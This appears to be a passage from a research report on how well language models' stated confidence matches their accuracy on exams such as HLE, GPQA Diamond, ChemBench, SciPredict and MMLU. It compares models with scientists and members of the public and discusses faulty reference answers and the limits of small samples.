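How much error is left after correction depends on how faulty the exam is. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points of accuracy on each block of changed questions and Gemini 3 Pro gained 30. If other faulty questions would respond in the same way, with confidence unchanged, the two models' errors would be as follows:

| Assumption about the text questions | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
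|---|---|---|
| No faults | 45 | 56 |
| Faults in 15.4%, the HLE team's disagreement rate | 39 | 51 |
| Faults only where Zhai and colleagues made changes | 36 | 49 |
| Faults there and in every uncertain question | 26 | 41 |

Only the first and third rows are measurements. The last row is deliberately extreme, since many of the 689 uncertain questions must be sound. It also assumes that uncertain questions are as common among the text questions as in the whole exam. Even in that case, more than half of GPT-5.2's error and nearly three-quarters of Gemini 3 Pro's would remain. The actual repairs removed a fifth of GPT-5.2's error and an eighth of Gemini 3 Pro's. If models' answers influenced some of the new reference answers, the true reduction was smaller.

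These corrections fix wrong reference answers and faulty question text, but they don't address the selection of questions that models had failed. No published test has measured the effect of that selection on current models. The selection doesn't make a large error unavoidable, however, because the second-placed model on Scale Labs' leaderboard has a calibration error of only 20 on the uncorrected exam.

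Wrong reference answers will matter more as models improve. Suppose a model matched Claude Opus 5.5's score of 61.4% and was certain of every answer. If 15% of the reference answers were wrong and these errors were spread evenly across the questions, the model's true accuracy would be 72%, and 11 of its 39 points of calibration error would come from the exam.

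## How well calibrated are models on GPQA, where they now answer most questions correctly?

The leading models of late 2026 almost certainly have small calibration errors on GPQA Diamond. They get about 95% of its questions right, so even a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have an error of only about 5 percentage points. Such a small error doesn't show that a model's confidence is lower when its answer is wrong. There appears to be no published calibration result on GPQA for any of these models, and the results for weaker models show heavy overconfidence.

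### Writing and checking the questions

A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each GPQA question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer then revised the question, and a third specialist tried to answer the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried, with access to the web.

The specialists who checked the questions chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark data, reports a figure of 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. The remaining 26% of answers could be unnoticed mistakes or the result of faults in the questions.

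A question could qualify for Diamond, the harder subset, even if one of the two experts answered it wrongly, as long as that expert had made a clear mistake. Many questions must have qualified this way, since the experts' accuracy on Diamond was 81.3%, according to LabIndex. The 65% that Artificial Analysis and others list beside models' Diamond scores is the experts' accuracy on the larger pool of questions. Neither figure is a fair human baseline for Diamond, because the experts' answers helped determine which questions it contains.

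When GPQA came out, GPT-4 answered 39% of its Diamond questions correctly. In tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra now gets 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%. Another ranking, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), no longer adds new models because scores have levelled off near the top. In its final version, from September 2026, 26 of the 138 entries score above 90%, and first place has fewer than five more correct answers than tenth.

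### Why a small error means little here

Suppose a model gets 92% of the questions right and states 97% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is 5 points, compared with 38 to 51 for the strongest models on HLE in May 2026. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't be used to tell them apart, and its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score of 0.076 is slightly worse than the 0.074 it would get by stating 92% every time.

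Suppose a second model also makes 16 mistakes on Diamond's 198 questions. It states 99% confidence in 178 answers, of which two are wrong, and 60% in the other 20, of which 14 are wrong. Its ECE is about 3 points, close to the first model's. Yet a user who checked only the 20 answers with 60% confidence would find 14 of the 16 mistakes.

High accuracy limits overconfidence but not underconfidence. At 96% accuracy, a model's average confidence can be at most 4 points too high, but it could be 20 or 30 points too low. If a leading model had a large calibration error on GPQA Diamond, it would therefore probably be underconfident.

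### Too few mistakes to study

Sixteen mistakes are too few to measure accuracy at low confidence levels. If a model gave ten answers at 50% confidence and got five right, its true accuracy at that level could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. HLE's scoring program puts about 100 answers in each group, so it would form only two groups here.

AUROC is also imprecise when there are so few mistakes. With 16 wrong answers and 182 right ones, a true AUROC of 0.75 could easily be measured as 0.65 or 0.85. At GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, there would be only about seven mistakes, and AUROC would be even less precise.

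Even accuracy is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on Diamond at 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. At 92% accuracy the standard error is about 2 points, so a 5-point mean gap is probably real, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between two models could easily be chance. Asking each question several times averages out the variation in a model's replies but doesn't add questions. Using the full set of 448 questions would help, though the experts agreed less on some of them.

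### Mistakes in the reference answers

Models now get so few questions wrong that a handful of faulty reference answers can account for a large share of their apparent errors. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with deliberate errors, experts reviewed GPQA Diamond again. They marked seven of its 198 questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. For several of these, one of the original checkers had also expressed doubt.

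*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a similar share using statistical methods, flagging six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed as possibly faulty. One of them asks which of four pitfalls in genomics most often cause errors that are hard to spot. The reference answer includes two of the pitfalls, and the leading alternative adds a third. Specialists did not check the six questions, so none is confirmed to be faulty.

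If all seven unreliable questions had wrong reference answers, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%. LabIndex reports a more pessimistic estimate from Epoch AI, that 5% to 10% of Diamond's questions are invalid and the ceiling is about 95%. The leading models already score above that.

A model can score above such a ceiling because the intended answer to a faulty question may still be predictable. One GPQA question asks for the Kraus representation of a quantum state, but only a quantum channel (a process that acts on states) has one. The question also contains an incorrect formula. Physicists could still find the intended option by elimination. Models may also have seen some of the answers in training, because the questions have been public since 2023.

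These faults make discrimination especially hard to interpret for the highest-scoring models. In the extreme case, GPT-6 Astra's seven or so mistakes could all be on the seven unreliable questions. A model with excellent judgement would then be confident in those answers and would appear unable to recognise its mistakes.

### Published results on GPQA

Calibration on GPQA has been measured on models that score well below the current leaders. In 2025, Mei and colleagues found four reasoning models poorly calibrated on GPQA. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest ECE on GPQA, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated across all five question sets. In Vals AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only about 75% of GPQA Diamond right, even with its reasoning mode on.

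Mei and colleagues also varied how much reasoning Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did before answering. Between the lowest and highest settings, average accuracy on GPQA rose by 10.8 points but ECE fell by only 5.5. If the error was all overconfidence, average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, offsetting roughly half the gain in accuracy.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) gives exact figures for GPQA and HLE, from tests of AI agents that could run code and search the web. The agents received all 448 GPQA questions without the answer options, so they had to produce each answer themselves.

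| Exam | Questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA without options | 448 | 45 points | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| HLE | 500 | 66 points | 0.531 | 0.614 |

Both Brier scores are more than twice the 0.25 that a model would get by always stating 50% confidence, and both AUROCs are only a little above chance. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models, and GPQA is much harder without answer options, so these figures are weak evidence of how today's leading models would do on Diamond. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample, so some of the error may come from the grading.

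The other recent result, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), covers only 50 GPQA questions and one small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI rank models on GPQA Diamond by accuracy but give no calibration figures.

The nearest evidence on newer models comes from other exams, and it is mixed. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared four models on about 8,000 questions from SuperGPQA, which is a separate set from GPQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ECE, under 6 points, and the highest AUROC. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of eight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images across 30 academic subjects, all eight were overconfident, Sonnet 5 by 10 points and the worst model by 60.

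ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 200 private questions, two more than Diamond has. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score of the 15 models, at 0.103. Gemini got 82.7% right, so stating that figure every time would have given it 0.143, and its confidence must have carried real information about which answers were right. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. But a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It is much easier to recognise that as a guess than to notice a mistake in one's own quantum mechanics.

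### From GPQA to HLE

A well-calibrated model's average confidence would fall as much as its accuracy does from GPQA Diamond to HLE. No one has published confidence figures for a leading model on both exams, but confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that averages 97% on HLE can have averaged at most 3 points higher on GPQA Diamond.

The Diamond scores below are from Vals AI. The confidence figures for o1 and o3 are measured averages, and the others are implied (accuracy plus calibration error).

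| Model | Accuracy on Diamond | Accuracy on HLE | Fall in accuracy | Confidence on HLE | Largest possible fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 3% | 51 points | 92% | 8 points |
| o1 | 73% | 8% | 65 points | 93% | 7 points |
| o3 | 84% | 20% | 64 points | 55% | 45 points |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 25% | 60 points | 75% | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 36% | 54 points | 83% | 17 points |
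| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95% | 46% | 49 points | 97% | 3 points |

None of the six models can have lowered its confidence enough. Implied confidence may be too high for the newer models, which would make their limits too low, but an error of several points would not close gaps this large. o3 comes closest, but even its 45 points would require certainty about every Diamond answer, which is unlikely because it averaged only 84% confidence on easy arithmetic.

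Accuracy is lower on HLE than on GPQA partly because a blind guess on GPQA is right a quarter of the time, while most HLE questions have no options. This difference doesn't justify poor calibration, because the prompt shows whether a question has options, and models could also adjust their confidence for that.

The results from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the agents' accuracy fell from GPQA, which they answered without multiple-choice options, to HLE. If overconfidence is about the same at every confidence level, the Brier score minus the square of the ECE equals *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is accuracy. The scores for token probabilities then give an accuracy of about 37% on GPQA and 10% on HLE. Adding the ECEs for stated confidence to these accuracies gives an average confidence of about 82% on GPQA and 76% on HLE, so confidence fell only about a quarter as much as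 accuracy.

A small model showed almost the same proportion in mathematics, even after training meant to improve its calibration. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on an easier and a harder set of problems. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

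Models can adjust their confidence to difficulty much better when the difficulty is plain from the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* gave 11 models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at death. Each model also stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the paper compared these estimates with official US life tables. At one year, the hardest level, average confidence was 34% and the true chance was about 10%.

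The researchers then measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A slope of 1 would mean that confidence didn't respond to difficulty at all, and 0 that it fell as much as it should. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the reasoning models made most of the necessary adjustment. However, a one-year window is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year one. A model's confidence may not fall in the same way between GPQA and HLE if the model lacks the knowledge needed to recognize that the HLE questions are harder.

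## How do models compare with chemists and other people in judging their own answers?

On ChemBench, models got more chemistry questions right than chemists did, but they were less likely to express doubt. Similarly, in a later study, scientists could tell which of their predictions to trust, but models could not. Comparisons with quiz players and members of the public give mixed results, and some models judge their answers about as well as people do.

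### ChemBench's one-sided comparison

The 19 chemists in ChemBench could use Google and chemistry software for part of the study, while the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Chemistry World reported that models still outperformed the chemists in every topic area. The Jena group also tested two AI agents with access to outside tools, but the best models without tools did better.

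According to Körner, the chemists sometimes admitted that they could not answer a question with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence. Jablonka noticed this most on questions about chemical structures, such as predicting a molecule's NMR spectrum (the signals its atoms give in a strong magnetic field). On these questions, the chemists hesitated more often and questioned their own conclusions.

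This comparison of confidence is one-sided because the researchers assessed how well the models rated the reliability of their answers, but Körner mentions only that the chemists hesitated, not that they gave ratings. A chemist who hesitated and then stated 80% confidence in a wrong answer would also have been overconfident. And if chemists hesitated as often over right answers as over wrong ones, their hesitation would not have helped tell the two apart. The chemists may also have had an easy cue, since someone who works on polymers knows when a question about analytical chemistry is outside their field.

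Some scores labelled "ChemBench" come from a different benchmark with the same name. *ChemLLM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of 4,100 multiple-choice questions to test a chemistry model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The questions cover nine tasks on molecules and reactions, such as predicting a reaction's yield or choosing a solvent. The model beat GPT-4 on six of the nine tasks, but these scores measure only accuracy, not calibration.

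Evidence on newer models' confidence in chemistry is thin. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) had models grade students' answers, including a set of chemistry explanations called RiceChem, and state their confidence in each grade. It compared two versions of the same Qwen3 model, one of which reasons at length before replying:

| Qwen3-80B version | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating its accuracy |
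|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 71.7% | 19.7 points | 91.4% | 0.240 | 0.203 |
| Thinking | 77.5% | 14.2 points | 91.7% | 0.187 | 0.174 |

The Thinking version's ECE is lower by almost exactly as much as its accuracy is higher. If both versions were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about the same, at 91% or 92%. Each version would also have had a better Brier score if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. Grading someone else's explanation is a different task from answering a chemistry question, but the pattern resembles the one on HLE, where most of the improvement in calibration error came from higher accuracy.

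### Scientists predicting experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant comparison with experts. It tested models and scientists on predicting the results of real experiments. Its 405 tasks come from papers published after 31 March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data. Half the tasks are in biology, a quarter in physics and a quarter in chemistry. Each one describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, then asks for the outcome.

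The 15 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all without web search. The scientists answered questions in their own subfields, and three-quarters of them had doctorates. Models and scientists both rated three things from 1 to 5:

- their confidence in the prediction
- the difficulty of the question
- its feasibility, meaning whether anyone could predict the outcome without running the experiment.

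Accuracy was similar, at 14% to 26% for the models and about 20% for the scientists, but only the scientists' ratings tracked how often they were right. The scientists were right about 5% of the time on tasks they gave the lowest feasibility rating and about 80% of the time on tasks they gave the highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and they often reported a confidence of 4 or 5 on questions where they were right only a fifth of the time.

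Sehwag and colleagues describe the scientists as strongly calibrated, but a rating from 1 to 5 is not a probability, so the result concerns discrimination rather than calibration. The published figures also put an upper limit on that discrimination. If the scientists were right 80% of the time at the top rating and at least 5% of the time at every other, the top rating can cover no more than a fifth of their answers, because 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20, their overall accuracy in percent. Their AUROC would then be at most about 0.88. That is still much higher than the models' AUROC, which must have been close to 0.5 if their accuracy was the same at every rating.

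The scientists' ratings also predicted how well the models did, with models more accurate on tasks that the scientists considered feasible or easy. Prior knowledge therefore can't explain the whole finding, although a scientist in exactly the right subfield might have rated a task as feasible and got it right after seeing the paper or hearing about the result. The descriptions must have contained signs of which outcomes were predictable, and the models' own ratings didn't reflect them.

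When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background knowledge chosen by experts, the models' accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average, but their confidence stayed roughly the same.

BrainBench, an earlier test of experimental predictions, had a different result. Models predicted neuroscience findings better than neuroscientists did, and both groups were more likely to be right when they were highly confident, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. So models' confidence is sometimes useful for this kind of task. SciPredict is the better guide to science in general because it covers 33 subfields and newer models.

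Neither test is much like HLE or GPQA. Even someone who knows everything published on a subject may be unsure how a new experiment will turn out, and a scientist can learn from experience which kinds of experiment tend to surprise people. Noticing a mistake in one's own calculation is a different skill, and the scientists may not have the same advantage there.

### Quiz players and members of the public

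People who are not scientists compare less favourably with models. In the Confidence Bench study by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, one volunteer answered the same 200 questions as the 15 models and stated a confidence for each. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, close to the best models' 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give 0.1875. Five models scored worse than that, even though they answered 55% to 69% of the questions correctly.

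The volunteer looks better when accuracy is taken into account:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

GPT-5 Nano is the fairest comparison with the volunteer because the two were equally accurate, and its Brier score was clearly worse. The volunteer's Brier score was half what a constant confidence of 70.5% would have given, a larger relative improvement than any model achieved. The volunteer also had the lowest ECE, at 5.3 points, compared with 6.7 for the best model.

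These results come from one person, so they can't show how people in general would do. The volunteer had internet access and exactly one minute per question. Asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, for example, they would know whether they had found the page or had run out of time and guessed. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Accuracy was 88% in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word lookup and 28% on the unknowable questions, which averages 66% over four equal categories rather than 70.5%. Apart from calculations, the test has little in common with a science exam.

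*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) had a larger human sample. In live quiz matches, 17 teams of experienced trivia players faced each other or one of three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. A moderator read out clues that became gradually easier, and a team could interrupt at any point to answer. Teams gained 10 points for a correct answer and could lose 5 for a wrong one. The researchers treated the decision to interrupt as a sign of confidence, and the matches produced 1,749 records of when teams answered and whether they were right.

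Most human teams had a better balance of right and wrong interruptions than the models, even though the strongest models knew more answers than most of the players. In a separate test with 15 players, people whose current answer was right were ready to interrupt more than 50% of the time for most of each question, compared with less than 45% for the models. GPT-4 was especially likely to interrupt early with a wrong answer. One player said the models knew a lot but were bad at judging how well they knew it.

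But interruptions are an imperfect measure of confidence. Under these scoring rules, a team with a chance *q* of being right can expect 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) points from answering, which is positive whenever *q* is above one third. Waiting brings easier clues but also gives the opponents a chance to answer first, so the best moment to interrupt depends on strategy as well as confidence. Human teams decided for themselves when to interrupt, but the researchers used records of human play on older questions to set a fixed threshold for the models, applied to a confidence figure computed from token probabilities. A different threshold would have changed how often the models interrupted.

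The questions also put the models at a disadvantage. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked, and they revised clues until it answered incorrectly. Their instructions encouraged clues that drew confident wrong answers. As with HLE's entry check, this makes overconfidence more likely on the finished set. Even so, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong interruptions than the human players in every subject category, and all three models did relatively well on science. Sung and colleagues warn that players differ so much in skill that the choice of players can decide the result of such a comparison.

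Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested a different kind of self-judgement. In five studies at Carnegie Mellon University, people and chatbots predicted American football results, predicted Oscar winners, identified quick sketches and answered two sets of trivia questions. Between 106 and 502 members of the public took part in each study. In the last three, participants estimated their total score both before and after the task, which shows whether they learned anything from doing it. Average results for the sketches and the first trivia set were as follows:

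| Task | Group | Number right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
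| 22 trivia questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in twenty, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14. On the trivia questions, however, both Claude models estimated their scores more accurately after the task than before it, while people did not. People's estimates fell to 9.7, below the 11 they could expect from guessing between the two options on each question. These trivia results do not fully fit Bittel's statement in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own account, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

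People's average estimates were also more accurate than their individual ones. Before the trivia task, their average estimate was within half a question of their average score. Individual estimates were off by 3.5 questions on average, but overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. ChatGPT's estimates were off by 3.4 questions on average, mostly in the same direction. By this measure of individual error, models did better than people in 13 of 24 comparisons across the five studies, equally well in four and worse in seven.

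People were no better than models at telling which of their own answers were right. Models' AUROC was higher than people's in 10 of 28 comparisons, lower in four and similar in the rest. On the first trivia set, people's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.65.

Cash and colleagues used the free versions of each chatbot from late 2023 to early 2025, which are now old. They note that repeated conversations with one chatbot are less independent than answers from different people. They also suggest that specialists would make a fairer comparison than the average person, since developers release only their best models. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how well chemists would judge their own answers to chemistry questions.

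Difficulty complicates all of these comparisons, because people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this hard–easy effect since the 1970s. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found the same pattern in 11 models. Their confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The paper favours the simple explanation that people's confidence is a noisy guide to their accuracy, so it falls too little as a test gets harder.

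If this holds for experts, most of them would probably be overconfident on HLE too, at least outside their own specialism. The ChemBench chemists got fewer questions right than the best models, so the hard–easy effect alone would have made them more overconfident. Their hesitation suggests they may have avoided this, but only confidence figures from the chemists could show whether they did.

### Readers judging a model's answer

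People often have to judge a model's answer without seeing a confidence figure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. The researchers showed 301 members of the public questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Participants saw either multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or short trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

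On the multiple-choice questions, readers generally believed the models to be more accurate than they were. They were also poor at picking out the mistakes. The models' confidence, computed from token probabilities, was a much better guide:

| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

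The models therefore had the information needed to find many of the mistakes, but their explanations didn't convey it. Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them separate right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 50%. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high, but this doesn't explain the readers' low AUROC.

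The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, as do many people who consult a model about an unfamiliar science. On the multiple-choice questions, they could also choose their own answer after reading the model's, and they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. Experts might do better, but when these participants changed the answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

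Readers judge a model's answers better when its wording matches its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write versions of each explanation that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then kept only the responses from readers who saw the version that matched the model's confidence. Among these responses, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025) noted that chatbots don't add such wording by default. It would help only where a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. On SciPredict's tasks, where models gave similar ratings to right and wrong predictions, phrases based on those ratings would have misled readers.

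## Does calibration differ between physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics?

Calibration probably differs between these fields, but no published study gives a reliable ranking. HLE's results by field include accuracy but not confidence. In the largest study of confidence by subject, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in natural science and formal reasoning, which includes mathematics, than in professional subjects such as law and medicine. The study did not establish which of those first two categories was worse, and it grouped physics, chemistry and biology together.

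### What a fair comparison needs

To compare calibration between two fields fairly, researchers need to use the same model and ask it for confidence in the same way. In Han and colleagues' study, changing only the prompt moved o3's calibration error on easy arithmetic by 15 points, so different prompts could make one field look much better calibrated than another.

The questions in each subject also need to be about equally hard for the model. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, models guessing a person's age at death were overconfident when the guess had to be within one year, but 11.5 points underconfident when it only had to be within 20 years. If physics questions are harder than biology questions, a similar shift could be mistaken for a difference between the sciences.

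The reference answers should be equally reliable in both fields. Each field also needs enough questions, and HLE has too few. Chemistry's 7% share suggests about 175 questions, but Phan and colleagues' published accuracies fit a total of 165. The text-only chemistry scores are all whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 of them having no image.

If a model gets 45% of 165 questions right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is

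1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 165) = 0.076,

or nearly 8 points either way. For the 1,000 or so mathematics questions, it is about 3 points. A difference of less than 8 points between the two fields could therefore be chance. If the model's confidence hardly varies, the same margins apply to its mean gap. HLE's scoring program also puts about 100 answers in each group, so the text-only chemistry questions would form a single group, and the RMS calibration error would simply be the size of the mean gap.

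Measuring a difference between two fields to within 5 points would take about 770 questions in each at 50% accuracy, or about 390 at 85%. MMLU-Pro is large enough, with 717 biology, 1,132 chemistry and 1,299 physics questions according to *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025). GPQA Diamond has only 86 in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025). A model with 95% accuracy in biology would get about one of those 19 questions wrong, and one wrong answer is too few to measure discrimination.

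### Accuracy by field on HLE

Phan and colleagues give these accuracies on text-only questions:

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Grok 2 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.3% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 8.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
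| o1 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1% | 5.4% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| o3-mini | 18.6% | 15.3% | 9.0% | 10.0% |

No field is consistently the easiest. Three models did best in mathematics, three in biology and medicine, and two in chemistry. Many of the differences amount to only a few questions. For example, GPT-4o answered three questions correctly in physics and two in chemistry.

o3-mini's lead in mathematics over chemistry is too large to be chance. It is 9.6 points, with a margin of about 6. If o3-mini's average confidence of 96% was the same in both fields, its mean gap was 77 points in mathematics and 87 in chemistry. It would look better calibrated in mathematics even though it expressed no more doubt about chemistry, where it made more mistakes.

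For o1 the order is reversed. If o1's average confidence of 93% held in both fields, its mean gap would be 86 points in mathematics and 83 in chemistry, though this difference is well within the margin of error. HLE's entry check may have evened out o1's scores across fields, because it removed exact-answer questions that o1 could answer, whatever the field. o3-mini wasn't part of the check, and its accuracy varies more between fields.

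*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found a larger difference on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning models were more than 25 points more accurate in physics than in the other sciences. Sampling error can't explain the lead over chemistry, because with 86 physics questions and 93 chemistry questions, the margin of error on the difference is at most 15 points. If the models had been equally confident in both fields, the gap between their mean confidence and their accuracy would also have differed by more than 25 points.

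That difference must have shrunk since 2025, because the leading models now get about 95% of Diamond right. Such a model makes about ten mistakes, and even if all ten were in chemistry, its accuracy there would be only 11 percentage points lower than in physics. If models are equally confident in both subjects, the difference between the subjects in the mean gap between confidence and accuracy would have narrowed by the same amount.

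### Confidence by subject on MMLU

AUROC is better suited to comparing fields because it doesn't depend on average confidence. For his study of 33 models, Cacioli sorted 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each. He then calculated each model's AUROC in every group:

| Group | Mean AUROC | Models with their highest AUROC here | Models with their lowest AUROC here |
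|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The applied group's lead over natural science and formal reasoning held up when Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times. The applied group came first every time, and the other two each finished in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. Easier questions don't explain the lead, because models had their lowest average accuracy, 83%, on the applied questions.

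Mean AUROC does not differ reliably between natural science and formal reasoning. The difference is 0.007, which is not statistically significant in Cacioli's test (p = 0.87). The order reverses when he gives more weight to the more precise results, with formal reasoning at 0.572 and natural science at 0.534. Of the 33 models, 17 have a higher AUROC in formal reasoning and 16 in natural science, about what chance would give.

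The formal reasoning group is also broader than mathematics, since it has at least eleven subjects and MMLU has only five in mathematics and statistics. The natural science group is mixed too. Its pool of 1,532 questions matches the combined size of nine MMLU subjects: three in physics, two in chemistry, two in biology, plus astronomy and anatomy. A random draw of 250 would include about 80 physics, 74 biology and 49 chemistry questions. At 90% accuracy, a model would get only about five of the chemistry questions wrong, so a separate AUROC for chemistry would be close to meaningless.

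The ranking changes when the comparison is between individual subjects rather than groups. Cacioli ranked 47 subjects by AUROC, leaving out those with fewer than 30 wrong answers across all the models. The average rank (lower is better) was 19.6 for applied subjects, 21.1 for natural science and 28.8 for formal reasoning, which puts natural science slightly above the middle. Applied subjects did not rank significantly higher than the other two groups combined.

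Results for single models are even less dependable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions but 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was no use for finding mistakes. Cacioli considers this difference too large to be sampling noise, although the model completed only 981 of the 1,500 questions. But when he randomly split the questions in half, a typical model's strong and weak groups in one half barely matched those in the other (median correlation 0.16). The study is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model's confidence is more useful in science or in mathematics.

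### Science questions in a trivia set

Science also came last in a study with a different kind of question and a different measure of confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gave four small open-weight models 5,000 trivia questions without answer options, of which 634 were about science and technology. He computed the models' confidence from token probabilities and measured its usefulness as

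information that confidence gives about correctness / initial uncertainty about correctness.

A value of 0 means that confidence reveals nothing about whether an answer is right, and higher values mean that it reveals more. Confidence was least informative in science and technology for all four models:

| Model | Science and technology | Next-lowest field | Highest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.140 | 0.241 (geography) | 0.350 (sports) |
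| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.148 | 0.184 (geography) | 0.303 (popular culture) |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.256 | 0.269 (sports) | 0.331 (popular culture) |
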